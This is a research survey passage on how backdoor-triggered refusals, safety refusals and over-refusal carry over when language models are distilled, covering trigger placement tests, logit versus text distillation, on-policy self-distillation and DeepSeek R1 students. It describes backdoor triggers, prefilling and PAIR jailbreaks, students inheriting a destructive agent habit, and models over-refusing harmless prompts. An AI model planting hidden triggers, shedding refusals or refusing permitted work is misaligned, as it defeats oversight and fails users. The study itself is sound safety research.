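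A student's refusal rule can also apply in fewer trigger positions than its teacher's. When Sumit and colleagues moved the trigger "tq" from the end of the instruction to the middle, the Gemma teachers still refused 44, 84 and 89 percent of the time. Their students refused 85 to 88 percent of the time with the trigger at the end, but only 10 to 14 percent with it in the middle. The no-teacher students had the same restriction, so it evidently came from the training prompts, where "tq" was always at the end. A tester who tried the trigger only in the middle would wrongly conclude that distillation had nearly removed the backdoor.

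The Qwen and Llama teachers already had this restriction and refused only 8 to 14 percent of the time when the trigger was moved inside the instruction. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024) reports a milder version in a small model that classified film reviews. The trigger phrase worked 99 percent of the time at the end of a review, where it had been during training, and 35 percent of the time at random positions.

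A more natural trigger produced something closer to ordinary over-refusal. Sumit and colleagues trained Qwen teachers to refuse when a prompt ended with "Please keep in mind the current regulatory climate." They also tested other endings, including three requests about the form of the reply, such as "Please make your answer concise and clearly organized." The teachers refused about 7 percent of prompts with those three endings, while their students refused about 27 percent. The students refused 96 percent of prompts with the real trigger, so they would have looked like almost perfect copies in a test that used only the trigger.

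The training data did little to show these students where the refusal rule stops applying, because it contained prompts with and without the trigger but none that paired a similar string with an ordinary answer. The backdoored test models in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) were trained on as many of these near misses as triggered examples, to make their rules more precise.

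Real refusals have the same problem. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to harmless wording in the harmful requests used for safety training. If a model learns to refuse "How do I make a bomb at home?", it may also learn to associate refusal with "How do I make" and "at home". In the models' internal representations, the harmless prompts they refused were closer to this kind of wording than the harmless prompts they answered were.

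Training on examples from both sides of the boundary can make refusals more selective. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) used pairs of political prompts about the same event or institution, one asking for an explanation and the other for propaganda. Adding these pairs to the training data sharply reduced refusals of the harmless prompts, while refusals of the harmful ones stayed high.

Pairs do not always work, however. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) tried to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter model to choose "unknown" on questions from the BBQ bias test that could not be answered from the text, pairing each with an answerable version. The model then chose "unknown" for nearly all the unanswerable questions, but also for most of the answerable ones. When Rath used only unanswerable questions, which made up 1 to 7 percent of the training data, the resulting models chose "Cannot be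 determined" on 63 to 95 percent of ordinary science questions, up from 14 percent. Most of them still answered the same questions as well as before when that option was absent, so they had learned to take the option whenever it was available.

A student can also end up with a narrower refusal rule than a very cautious teacher has. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the student trained on the teacher's probabilities did not over-refuse.

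### Testing whether a refusal was inherited

When checking a student for an inherited backdoor, Sumit and colleagues recommend training a second student without a teacher on the same prompts. They also recommend testing the teacher and student on strings similar to the trigger, and with the trigger in several positions.

Suppose a developer trains a student on a teacher's replies, which include refusals of 150 requests for help with weapons. The developer could train a second student on the same refusals but with human answers to all the other prompts. If both students refused new weapons requests equally often, the refusals in the data would be enough to explain the result. If only the first student refused them, the teacher's other replies would have contributed something, though perhaps only because they were easier to learn from, as may have happened with Qwen.

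The developer would also need harmless prompts that resemble the dangerous ones, such as questions about storing pesticides safely. If the teacher answered 90 percent of these and the student 40 percent, the student would have learned to refuse dangerous requests but not to distinguish them from harmless ones as well as the teacher does.

The same control matters when refusals disappear. Rath trained students on about 52,000 general instructions, using human answers, a teacher's text or a teacher's logits as targets. He counted the BBQ questions on which a model had declined to guess before training but chose the stereotyped answer afterwards. Because answers sometimes change by chance, he subtracted the rate at which this happened when he reran the original model.

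| Student | Human answers | Teacher's text | Teacher's logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.0 points | 5.8 points | 0.4 points |
| OLMo 2 1B | 11.0 points | 9.9 points | 19.7 points |

About half of the Gemma student's 5.8-point loss also occurred with human answers (first column), so not all of it can be attributed to distilling text. Logits preserved more refusals than text in Gemma but fewer in OLMo. The Gemma result deserves more weight, because the original OLMo model was so inconsistent that 27 percent of its refusals became stereotyped answers when Rath ran it again. But the Gemma student trained on logits also declined more questions overall, 87 percent compared with 77 percent before training, which made it less likely to lose any particular refusal.

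Controls can also lower the estimate of how much dangerous behaviour transferred. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a student of a teacher with a destructive habit chose a destructive first action 35.5 percent of the time, up from 1.2 percent before training. A control student whose training data lacked the habit reached 16.4 percent, because it learned from the format of the data to act at once instead of investigating. When the test let students investigate first, the controls scored only about 2 percentage points above the untrained model, while the student of the destructive teacher still scored almost 22 points above it. Part of the original effect was therefore real, but a comparison with the untrained model alone would have overstated it.

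The main gap in Sumit and colleagues' own results is that they trained no text-only students in Gemma with a randomly placed trigger. The teacher helped a great deal in that setting, and without those students it is unknown whether text alone would have been enough. The researchers also added their text-only and no-teacher students after seeing the main results, and their exact-match count could again have missed paraphrased refusals.

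The rule was also as arbitrary as Mansurov and colleagues' backdoors, so it may be harder to learn than a real safety refusal. Student size could matter too. The students in the main comparison all had a billion parameters or fewer, and Sumit and colleagues trained only one larger student, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They used LoRA and a single teacher with a randomly placed trigger, and the student refused no more often on "tq" than on the other strings.

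## Distilling probabilities on harmless tasks and on safety prompts

Training a student on a teacher's probabilities does not by itself preserve the student's refusals. When three safety-trained students learned from larger models' probabilities on harmless tasks, all three became more willing to answer harmful requests, and they generally did no better than students trained on human answers alone. Results are much better when the training prompts include harmful requests and the teacher scores the student's own answers. But the experiments that found this changed several things at once, so they do not show how much of the benefit comes from the probabilities.

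### Logits on harmless prompts

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues distilled Llama 3.1 8B into Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 9B into Gemma 2 2B, and Qwen2.5 7B into Qwen2.5 3B. All six models were chatbots with safety training. The transfer prompts were about 11,000 harmless, everyday instructions from Dolly.

The loss had two parts with equal weight:

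$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{human}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S)$$

The first part trained the student on the human-written answers in Dolly, and the second moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This is logit distillation mixed with ordinary fine-tuning, since neither part used replies sampled from the teacher as targets.

Half of the students trained in the chat format, which marks the user's and the model's turns with special tokens. The other half trained in a plain format, which labels the text "Instruction" and "Response". The main tests used the chat format for all students. Each cell below gives the unsafe-response rates before distillation, after plain-format distillation and after chat-format distillation.

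| Test | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.0 / 3.1 / 5.0% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 4.0% | 0.0 / 1.1 / 5.9% |
| JailbreakBench | 7.3 / 6.0 / 8.8% | 1.5 / 1.5 / 6.5% | 2.8 / 3.3 / 11.0% |
| SORRY-Bench | 26.7 / 27.4 / 30.9% | 16.0 / 19.2 / 51.4% | 36.3 / 34.9 / 41.0% |
| HarmBench | 12.2 / 29.8 / 39.8% | 11.6 / 14.3 / 19.6% | 17.7 / 17.8 / 30.8% |

After chat-format distillation, every student was less safe on every test. Budathoki and colleagues also trained students on the human answers alone, which shows what the logits added. The Qwen student came out within 2 points of the distilled one on all four tests. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was 53.2 percent with human answers and 51.4 percent with the logits added. Llama's rate on HarmBench was 22.5 percent with human answers and 39.8 percent with the logits, so there the teacher's probabilities seem to have made things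 worse. (The paper also lists rates near zero on AdvBench and JailbreakBench for Llama and Gemma students trained on human answers, but these look like fractions printed as percentages.)

The logits probably did not help because the transfer prompts were all harmless, so the loss did not penalize changes in the student's responses to dangerous requests.

### Chat format and plain format

Plain-format training did much less damage in these tests, apart from Llama's result on HarmBench. The students also learned less from it. Their answers to ordinary instructions scored 24 to 25 for overlap with reference answers, compared with 29 to 30 for the chat-format students and 20 to 22 before distillation.

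The difference also appears in the students' activations. Budathoki and colleagues measured the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in each student before and after distillation. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 if the direction is unchanged, was 0.97 to 0.99 after plain-format training and 0.53 to 0.75 after chat-format training.

They suggest training in the plain format and deploying in the chat format, but their own further tests weaken that advice. On SORRY-Bench requests in the plain format, the plain-format students' rates were well above those of the original models: 51 percent against 35 for Llama, 41 against 20 for Gemma and 58 against 45 for Qwen. The plain-format Qwen student also did worse than the chat-format one, whose rate was 54 percent. Part of the damage had apparently moved to a format that the main tests did not cover, and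 anyone who downloads a model's weights can choose the format.

In another test, the teacher and student read the same instruction in different formats. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was 51.4 percent when both used the chat format, 18.3 percent when only the student did, and 16.9 percent when only the teacher did. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format is the main cause, but these figures suggest that the large loss occurs only when both use the chat format.

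The 18.3 percent rate is surprising because that student also learned from human answers in the chat format, which alone had produced a rate of 53.2 percent. The teacher's plain-format probabilities may have held the student close to its original behaviour. They may also have kept it from learning much. Usefulness scores for the mixed pairs would settle this, but the paper doesn't give any.

The direction of the KL divergence also mattered. After plain-format training, Llama's HarmBench rate was 29.8 percent with forward KL but 12.6 percent with reverse KL, almost exactly its rate before training. After chat-format training, the rates were 39.8 and 26.6 percent. Changing the loss on the same probabilities can therefore preserve more refusals, though reverse KL did not preserve them all in the chat format.

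### On-policy distillation

An obvious remedy is to put harmful requests among the transfer prompts. That alone is not reliable, since o1-mini's answers to dangerous prompts made two of three students less safe. On-policy distillation, which Google also used in Gemma's post-training, changes who writes the answers as well:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes an answer with its current weights.
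2. The teacher reads the prompt and the student's answer. It writes nothing, but computes its own probabilities for the next token at every position.
3. The loss measures the gap between the two models' probabilities at each position, and training reduces it.
4. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

With the reverse KL divergence, the loss for a set of prompts $\mathcal{D}$ is

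$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) \right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the student's answer and $y_{<t}$ is the part of it before position $t$.

A student might start its answer to the request for help breaking into a neighbour's car with "First". At that position, the student gives "First" a probability of 60 percent and "I" 30 percent, while the teacher gives them 3 and 88 percent. Forward KL divergence pushes each token's logit by the difference between the two probabilities, so it pushes "First" down with a strength of 0.57 and "I" up with a strength of 0.58. If the student and teacher give "Sorry" 5 and 7 percent, and all other tokens are counted as one, reverse KL pushes harder, at about 0.90 and 0.77. Reverse KL pushes weakly when the student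 gives refusals almost no probability, but strongly when the student often complies and already gives refusals some probability.

At the second position, the text already contains "First", which would begin only 3 percent of the teacher's own replies. A collection of those replies would therefore contain few examples of how to continue from there. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores this position anyway. If it assigns a high probability to a continuation such as "I should say that I can't help with this", the student learns to recover from a bad start.

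The teacher may instead favour the next step of the instructions. *EOPSA* (2026) describes this as a basic flaw of the method, in which the teacher's guidance collapses in the later part of an answer that began unsafely. The most useful corrections therefore come early in the answer.

### A model that teaches itself to refuse

On-policy distillation for safety needs a teacher that is safer than the student, but the teacher can be the same model with better instructions. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use this approach in OPSA, the method described in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student that reads an extra instruction before each prompt. The instruction labels harmful requests as harmful and tells the teacher to only refuse, while for harmless requests it tells the teacher to answer fully and without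 disclaimers. The student never sees either instruction, so training has to build the behaviour into its weights.

Fu and colleagues compared the teacher's and student's probabilities on 500 answers that Qwen3 0.6B had written to harmful prompts. The gap was largest in the first ten tokens and had faded after about 30. It was also concentrated on certain tokens, such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and on the formatting marks that begin a structured answer. OPSA's loss covers every position, but the gradient is close to zero where teacher and student already agree, so most of the correction falls on the few tokens that determine whether the student refuses or complies.

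Ordinary fine-tuning on a written refusal, by contrast, weights every token equally. Fu and colleagues believe this is one reason safety training often reduces a model's reasoning ability.

The choice of instruction was critical, because scoring every token is of little use if the teacher behaves barely more safely than the student. The researchers generated 30 candidate instructions and measured how often each one turned the frozen model's unsafe answer to a harmful prompt into a safe one. For Qwen3 0.6B, a mild instruction worked on 11 percent of the prompts, and the strictest of three that they studied closely worked on 77.5 percent. In small training runs, students of the mildly instructed teacher still gave unsafe answers to 73 percent of HarmBench prompts, compared with 5 percent for students of the strictly instructed one.

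The main experiment used 40,000 harmful and harmless prompts and five reasoning models, three from Qwen and two small R1 models from DeepSeek. For comparison, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on filtered text that it had written itself, as Lee and colleagues had done. The results below are averages of three tests for the unsafe-response rate, two for over-refusal, and five for reasoning in mathematics, science and coding.

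| Model | Unsafe: before / text / OPSA | Over-refusal: text / OPSA | Reasoning: before / text / OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.9 / 19.0 / 15.4% | 14.8 / 6.4% | 51.7 / 44.3 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 49.2 / 13.8 / 3.9% | 4.6 / 11.9% | 71.4 / 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.3 / 1.1 / 1.9% | 8.1 / 6.2% | 84.0 / 83.3 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 73.3 / 42.0 / 32.3% | 13.9 / 6.3% | 61.2 / 57.6 / 60.9 |
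| R1-Distill 8B | 54.8 / 10.0 / 8.8% | 8.0 / 4.1% | 73.0 / 71.1 / 71.8 |

Both methods made every model much safer. Models trained with OPSA gave unsafe responses 12.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 17.2 percent after text fine-tuning, and kept nearly all of their original reasoning ability. OPSA also caused less over-refusal on average, though not in Qwen3 1.7B, which refused 21 percent of the harmless prompts in one test after OPSA training. All five models had refused fewer than 2 percent of harmless prompts before training, so OPSA reduced the over-refusal caused by safety training but did not eliminate it.

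OPSA's advantage over text fine-tuning was clearest against prefilling, an attack that forces the model's answer to begin with a few compliant words. Prefilling succeeded in 14.3 percent of attempts against the text-trained R1-Distill 1.5B and 3.6 percent against the OPSA version, and it never succeeded against the two larger Qwen models trained with OPSA. This fits the idea that the student has learned to recover from a bad start. Against PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request until it works, OPSA did worse than text fine-tuning in three of the five models.

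Fu and colleagues trained with an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL. *PolicyAlign* (2026), a similar method whose teacher reads a written safety policy, argues for reverse KL alone because a student need not reproduce every acceptable refusal as long as it avoids unsafe answers. In the tests on Qwen3 0.6B, none of the three options was clearly best. Forward KL gave the lowest unsafe-response rate, 11.8 percent, but the highest over-refusal rate, 10.3 percent. The mixture's rates were 15.4 and 6.4 percent, and reverse KL fell between the two on both measures.

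*SafeSteer* narrows the correction further. Its teacher is the same model with a refusal direction added to its activations, and its loss covers only the 50 vocabulary tokens that this direction promotes most consistently. Training on 100 harmful prompts and no ordinary data lowered the average unsafe-response rate of Qwen2.5 7B from 4.6 to 1.5 percent and left general ability about the same. For Llama 3 8B, the rate fell only from 3.8 to 3.5 percent.

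### The probabilities or the student's own answers

Comparing OPSA with text fine-tuning comes close to testing logits against text, because both methods used the same prompts and starting weights. But three other differences could each explain some of the gap. The OPSA students learned from answers they generated during training, while the text students learned from a fixed set. The text method also used a classifier to remove unsafe answers, and only OPSA's teacher was instructed to be helpful on harmless prompts.

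Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolate one of them in *Can Native Safety Travel?* by using the teacher's probabilities in both arms and changing who wrote the answers. The teacher, SafeLM 1.7B, had learned safety during pre-training from web text in which its developers had rewritten unsafe passages or turned them into refusals. Each student started as SmolLM2 1.7B, a model of the same design with ordinary pre-training, and also received the same conventional safety fine-tuning.

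Shang and colleagues then trained each model on school mathematics, because such harmless training often weakens refusals. The table shows the average unsafe-response rate on four tests before and after the mathematics training, and general ability before it.

| Training | Unsafe, before mathematics | Unsafe, after mathematics | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety fine-tuning alone | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0 |
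| With SafeLM's probabilities on its own text | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5 |
| With SafeLM's probabilities on the student's text | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2 |
| SafeLM itself, after the same fine-tuning | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4 |

Before training on mathematics, the two distilled students looked equally safe. Afterwards, the student distilled from probabilities on SafeLM's text was no safer than one trained without a teacher. Full probabilities were evidently not enough to make the refusals last. The comparison is imperfect because the first distilled student used forward KL and the second used reverse KL.

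The choice of teacher also mattered. When Shang and colleagues repeated the on-policy training with a teacher whose safety came only from post-training, the student's rate rose from 1.8 to 15.8 percent after the mathematics training. When unsafe answers made up 20 percent or more of the later training data, the student distilled from SafeLM did no better than one with safety fine-tuning alone, while SafeLM itself remained much safer.

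The experiments with Llama students, whose tokenizer differs from SafeLM's, show how much safety can depend on matching probabilities to the right tokens. After the mathematics training, Llama 3.2 3B gave unsafe answers 18.7 percent of the time with safety fine-tuning alone. The rate was higher, at 23.6 percent, when the loss compared the models' sorted probabilities, which taught the student only the shape of the teacher's distribution. It was lower, at 11.6 percent, when the loss first lined up the stretches of text and then matched tokens with the same spelling.

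### Approximating on-policy training with text

A rival that receives only the teacher's text can still sample answers from the student and compare them with the teacher's, although it cannot use the teacher to score the student's answers token by token.

Generative adversarial distillation, which Ye, Dong and colleagues introduced in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, uses a discriminator in place of the missing logits. The discriminator gives each reply a single score $D$. For a teacher's reply $y_T$ and a student's reply $y_S$ to the same prompt, its loss is

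$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y_T) - D(y_S)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the discriminator scores the teacher's reply further above the student's. If GPT-5-Chat refused the request about the neighbour's car and the student gave instructions, the discriminator could learn to mark the instructions down. But it would give one score to the whole reply, whereas a teacher's logits would show that the trouble began at "First".

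The discriminator also has to keep learning. When Ye and colleagues froze it, the student exploited it within about 300 steps, writing replies of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. When the discriminator kept learning, training remained stable for thousands of steps. The student also copied fewer of GPT-5-Chat's exact phrases than a student fine-tuned on the same text, but GPT-4o rated its answers higher.

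Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, replaced the discriminator with something much simpler. Before training, the student answers every prompt once. Each of these answers is then paired with GPT-5-Chat's answer to the same prompt, and the student, after a short period of ordinary fine-tuning, learns to prefer the teacher's. The loss comes from direct preference optimisation, a common method for training on pairs of better and worse answers:

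$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_S(y_T \mid x)}{p_0(y_T \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_S(y_S \mid x)}{p_0(y_S \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the student after ordinary fine-tuning, and $\beta$ controls how far training may move the student from $p_0$. The loss falls when the teacher's answer becomes more likely and the student's old answer becomes less likely. Chen and colleagues' method matched or beat the adversarial method in 15 of 16 comparisons, and it cut training for a 7-billion-parameter student from about 40 hours to four.

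It was important that the worse answers came from the student itself. When they came from a different model, the score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student fell from 49.2 to 48.0. Replacing the student's original answers with newer ones partway through training also lowered the score, perhaps because the improved student's answers were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's.

SODA's effect on refusals would depend on which model was more cautious. If the student used to comply and the teacher refuses, the pair trains the student directly against complying. If the student used to refuse and the teacher answers, the loss penalizes the refusal. Even when both refuse, training makes the student's own wording less likely, which could weaken a refusal that was working.

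Both studies used GPT-4o to grade answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, so a short, correct refusal could easily lose marks for lack of detail. Neither study reported rates of unsafe responses or over-refusal. A higher score from either method is therefore no evidence that the student kept or acquired a teacher's caution.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, came closer to testing whether safety transfers. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on GPT-5.1's answers to prompts about both helpfulness and harmlessness. A judge model preferred the student's answers to the original model's in 79.0 percent of decided comparisons after ordinary fine-tuning. This rose to 85.8 percent after further training against a discriminator that uses only eight features of a reply, including its length and a harmlessness score from another model. These win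 rates reflect safety along with everything else that makes an answer better. In one conversation with a child who asked about weapons, the original model refused and then suggested some anyway, while both trained versions kept refusing, so fine-tuning on text was enough in that case.

### The missing comparison on ordinary refusals

A limited search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no experiment that compared how often students refuse dangerous requests after learning from either the text or the logits of the same ordinary safety-trained teacher, with the prompts and everything else held fixed. Shang and colleagues leave transfer without logits to future work. Zhang and colleagues cite an anonymous paper in which logit distillation made a student much less certain on safety tasks, but a less certain student does not necessarily answer more harmful requests.

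Rath's comparison of human answers, teacher text and teacher logits has nearly the right design, but it measured whether students declined to guess on questions about stereotypes. The backdoor experiments used arbitrary rules instead of ordinary refusals.

The missing experiment would not be difficult with an open-weight teacher. A developer could sample one reply from Gemma 2 9B to each of several thousand harmful, borderline and harmless prompts, then train two copies of Gemma 2 2B on those replies. One copy would learn from the sampled tokens and the other from the teacher's full probabilities at the same positions. A third copy could learn from the teacher's probabilities on answers it generates itself, using the same KL direction as the second, which would separate the benefit of the logits from the benefit of on-policy training.

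Borderline prompts would be the most informative, because the logits show how often the teacher refuses and a single sampled reply does not. Copies trained on the teacher's replies should behave alike on requests that the teacher almost always refuses. The test would also have to measure over-refusal.

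## Reasoning models trained on another model's written reasoning

DeepSeek fine-tuned its small R1 models on text from their teacher, although it owned the teacher and could have distilled from its logits. The small models became very good at mathematics and coding for their size. Compared with ordinary chatbots of similar size, four of them refused more harmless moral questions and admitted ignorance less often, but leaked less private data.

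These differences did not all come from R1. Most of the students started from models without safety training, so they had no trained refusals to lose. DeepSeek's training text probably also contained few examples of refusals.

### DeepSeek's recipe

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models on about 800,000 samples, going through them two or three times. The company didn't use reinforcement learning on the students afterwards, because it wanted to show what distillation could do alone. On a high-school mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6 percent of the problems, while a model of the same size trained only with reinforcement learning solved 47.0 percent. The students came from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, whose tokenizers differ from DeepSeek's, which is a likely reason for using text.

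About 600,000 of the samples contained reasoning about mathematics, code, science or logic. DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem and kept only the correct ones, so refusals were unlikely to be kept. The other 200,000 samples covered subjects such as writing, factual questions and translation, and some came from the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chatbot. These samples could have included refusals, although safety is not on the paper's list of subjects. They were also short, making up only about 6 percent of the training set's 4.3 billion tokens by the paper's counts.

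The paper describes the samples as generated with R1, but the reasoning came from an earlier version trained with one round of reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning. To produce R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned its own base model on the same 800,000 samples and then gave it a second round of reinforcement learning, which included rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. The students did not go through the second round, and neither did the model that wrote their reasoning samples.

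The students also started from different models. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter students started from Qwen2.5-Math models, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter students from ordinary Qwen2.5 models, and the 8-billion-parameter student from Llama 3.1. These five starting models had only been pre-trained. Only the 70-billion-parameter student started from a finished chatbot, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

### How safe the teacher was

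Even the finished R1 was less cautious than DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek built from the same base model. On its own test of 1,120 questions, DeepSeek found that R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2 percent of the time and V3 17.6 percent. With jailbreaks added, the rates rose to 85.9 percent for R1 and 36.4 percent for V3. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study, also found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3, and noted that R1 had not had extensive safety training.

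DeepSeek's online service adds an external safeguard. It flags suspicious conversations with a list of keywords, then uses V3 to decide whether to withdraw the answer. This cut R1's unsafe-response rate under jailbreaks from 85.9 to 4.3 percent. Anyone who downloads R1 or one of its students gets the model without the safeguard.

A student trained on R1's full responses learns from the reasoning as well as the final answers, and the reasoning contained more unsafe material than the answers did. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, R1 without the external safeguard got a safety score of 58.0 percent when DeepSeek hid the reasoning and 35.0 percent when DeepSeek included it. DeepSeek attributes much of R1's weakness on this test to requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly warns that reasoning can contain risks that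 do not appear in the answer.

### Six tests of four students

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, tested the R1 students with 1.5, 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They compared them with the instruction-tuned chatbots of the same sizes from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and measured several dispositions at once:

- In the moral test, the model labels a short scenario "wrong" or "not wrong", for example one in which somebody tells a scared little brother that the dentist will hurt. The students refused 32.00 percent of these harmless prompts, compared with 0.52 percent for the chatbots.
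- In the knowledge test, the model answers questions about news from August to December 2025, after the training data of every model ended. It should usually admit that it doesn't know. The students refused only 8.15 percent of the time and the chatbots 24.52 percent.
- In the stereotype test, the model agrees or disagrees with a statement such as "Rich people are smelly." With neutral instructions, the rate of stereotyped replies was 10.50 percent for the students and 4.91 percent for the chatbots.
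- In the privacy test, the prompt contains personal details of five people and asks the model to repeat one of them. When the prompt also included three examples of refusing such requests, the students leaked the detail 5.12 percent of the time and the chatbots 22.36 percent.
- In the toxicity test, the model continues an offensive opening and an automatic detector scores the result from 0 to 100. With neutral instructions, the students averaged 20.28 and the chatbots 17.72.
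- In the safety test, the model receives requests for help with violence, fraud and other harm. The share it handled safely fell from 80 percent for the chatbots to 20 percent for the students. This is the largest of these six changes, but the paper gives only these round figures, without a breakdown by model.

The averages for the other tests conceal large differences between students. Each cell below gives the chatbot's result and then the student's.

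| Test | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless moral prompts | 0 / 50% | 0 / 16% | 2 / 21% | 1 / 41% |
| Refuses questions past the cutoff | 29 / 13% | 17 / 12% | 24 / 0.4% | 37 / 7% |
| Gives stereotyped replies | 16 / 39% | 2 / 2% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 1% |
| Leaks details despite protective examples | 42 / 5% | 10 / 12% | 43 / 2% | 17 / 2% |
| Toxicity score | 12 / 23 | 33 / 16 | 27 / 22 | 8 / 20 |

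The rise in stereotyped replies comes almost entirely from the smallest student. When the instructions encouraged hostility to a particular group, the Llama student's bias rate was 22 percent, compared with 79 percent for its chatbot. Toxicity rose in two students and fell in two.

The chatbot averages also include a fifth model, Qwen3 4B, which has no distilled counterpart. Kini and colleagues report that accuracy on the moral test fell from 59.1 percent for the chatbots to 52.5 percent for the students. Without Qwen3 4B, the chatbots average 53.4 percent, and the differences in both accuracy and toxicity nearly disappear.

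Some of the moral refusals may not reflect caution. The students' refusal rate rose to 73.70 percent on longer scenarios of up to six paragraphs, but a reasoning model that loses track of a long text and never gives a verdict could produce the same pattern. Another model in the study, s1.1-1.5B, supposedly refused every long scenario when the prompt contained no examples and 0.2 percent of them when it contained five, which looks more like trouble with the answer format than a moral objection.

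The privacy gains come partly from more refusals. With the protective examples, the four students explicitly refused about 86 percent of requests, compared with about 70 percent for the four matching chatbots. When the three examples instead showed a model giving out personal details, the students leaked details 49.70 percent of the time, compared with 96.53 percent for the chatbots. But the students refused only about 15 percent of these requests. In the remaining third of cases they neither leaked nor refused, so some of the improvement may come from failing to repeat the detail correctly.

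### Teacher, reasoning training or starting weights

DeepSeek trained the four R1 students from pre-trained models, so Kini and colleagues' description of reasoning models as conversions of instruction-tuned chatbots is wrong for these four. The students and the chatbots had different post-training. The two smallest students also started from different pre-trained models than their chatbots did, ones specialised in mathematics. If a student answers a dangerous request that its chatbot refuses, the student may simply never have learned to refuse it.

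The smallest student's bias is a good example. R1, the teacher, did about as well as V3 on bias, with scores of 96.6 and 96.7 percent respectively on the BBQ test and unsafe-response rates of 19.7 and 20.3 percent on DeepSeek's questions about discrimination. These results show little sign of a weakness that the student could have copied. The student's small size and specialised starting model are more plausible causes, although Kini and colleagues did not test that starting model.

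Unsafe answers to dangerous requests are harder to trace to a single cause, because R1's own weakness, the lack of refusals in the samples and the untrained starting models would each make a student more likely to give them.

Models trained on the same teacher's reasoning can also behave in nearly opposite ways when the selection of text and the starting weights differ. The s1.1 models, like the R1 students, learned from reasoning that R1 had written, but from a far smaller set of examples, and Kini and colleagues class them as fine-tuned rather than distilled. On average they refused 77.39 percent of questions past the knowledge cutoff, compared with 8.15 percent for the R1 students. They leaked private details 82.72 percent of the time despite the protective examples.

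Reinforcement learning added after distillation seems to have changed refusal rates much less. DeepScaleR-1.5B is the smallest R1 student after further reinforcement learning on mathematics. It refused 46 percent of the harmless moral prompts and 14 percent of the questions past the cutoff, both within a few points of the original student's rates.

Results for other reasoning models are also mixed. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that models distilled by fine-tuning, including the R1 students, systematically became less safe. It also found that reasoning helped OpenAI's GPT-OSS models and GLM-4.5-Air resist stronger jailbreaks but made Qwen3-32B's unsafe-response rate 3.1 times higher on one test. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) compared reasoning models made by distillation with others made by reinforcement learning and found that safety varied widely. Whether reasoning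 strengthens or weakens refusal evidently depends on the rest of the training.

### Admitting ignorance

The 70-billion-parameter student allows a better test, because its starting model was a finished chatbot that anyone can download. *AbstentionBench* (2025) compared the student with that chatbot on reasoning problems, some of which were unanswerable, for instance because a necessary fact was missing. The student recognised and declined significantly fewer of the unanswerable problems on every reasoning dataset, even though its accuracy improved on two multiple-choice datasets.

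Here the starting weights were the same, so DeepSeek's fine-tuning must have caused the drop. The comparison can't show whether R1's particular habits mattered or whether any large set of solved problems would have had the same effect. A simple explanation is that DeepSeek's filter kept only correct solutions to problems with a known answer, so hundreds of thousands of examples trained the student to treat every problem as having an answer.

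Kini and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their students also declined fewer questions about news from 2023, which the models should be able to answer. The four matching chatbots refused 27 percent of questions about events after the cutoff and 12 percent of the earlier ones, while the students refused 8 and 5 percent. The students had become more willing to answer in general and worse at telling the two kinds of question apart.

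A model may recognise that a question has no answer and still answer it. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) studied this problem in reasoning models and corrected it with much the same method that OPSA uses for refusals. The student wrote answers to a single unanswerable question, and a frozen copy of the student, given a two-sentence instruction to abstain, scored them.

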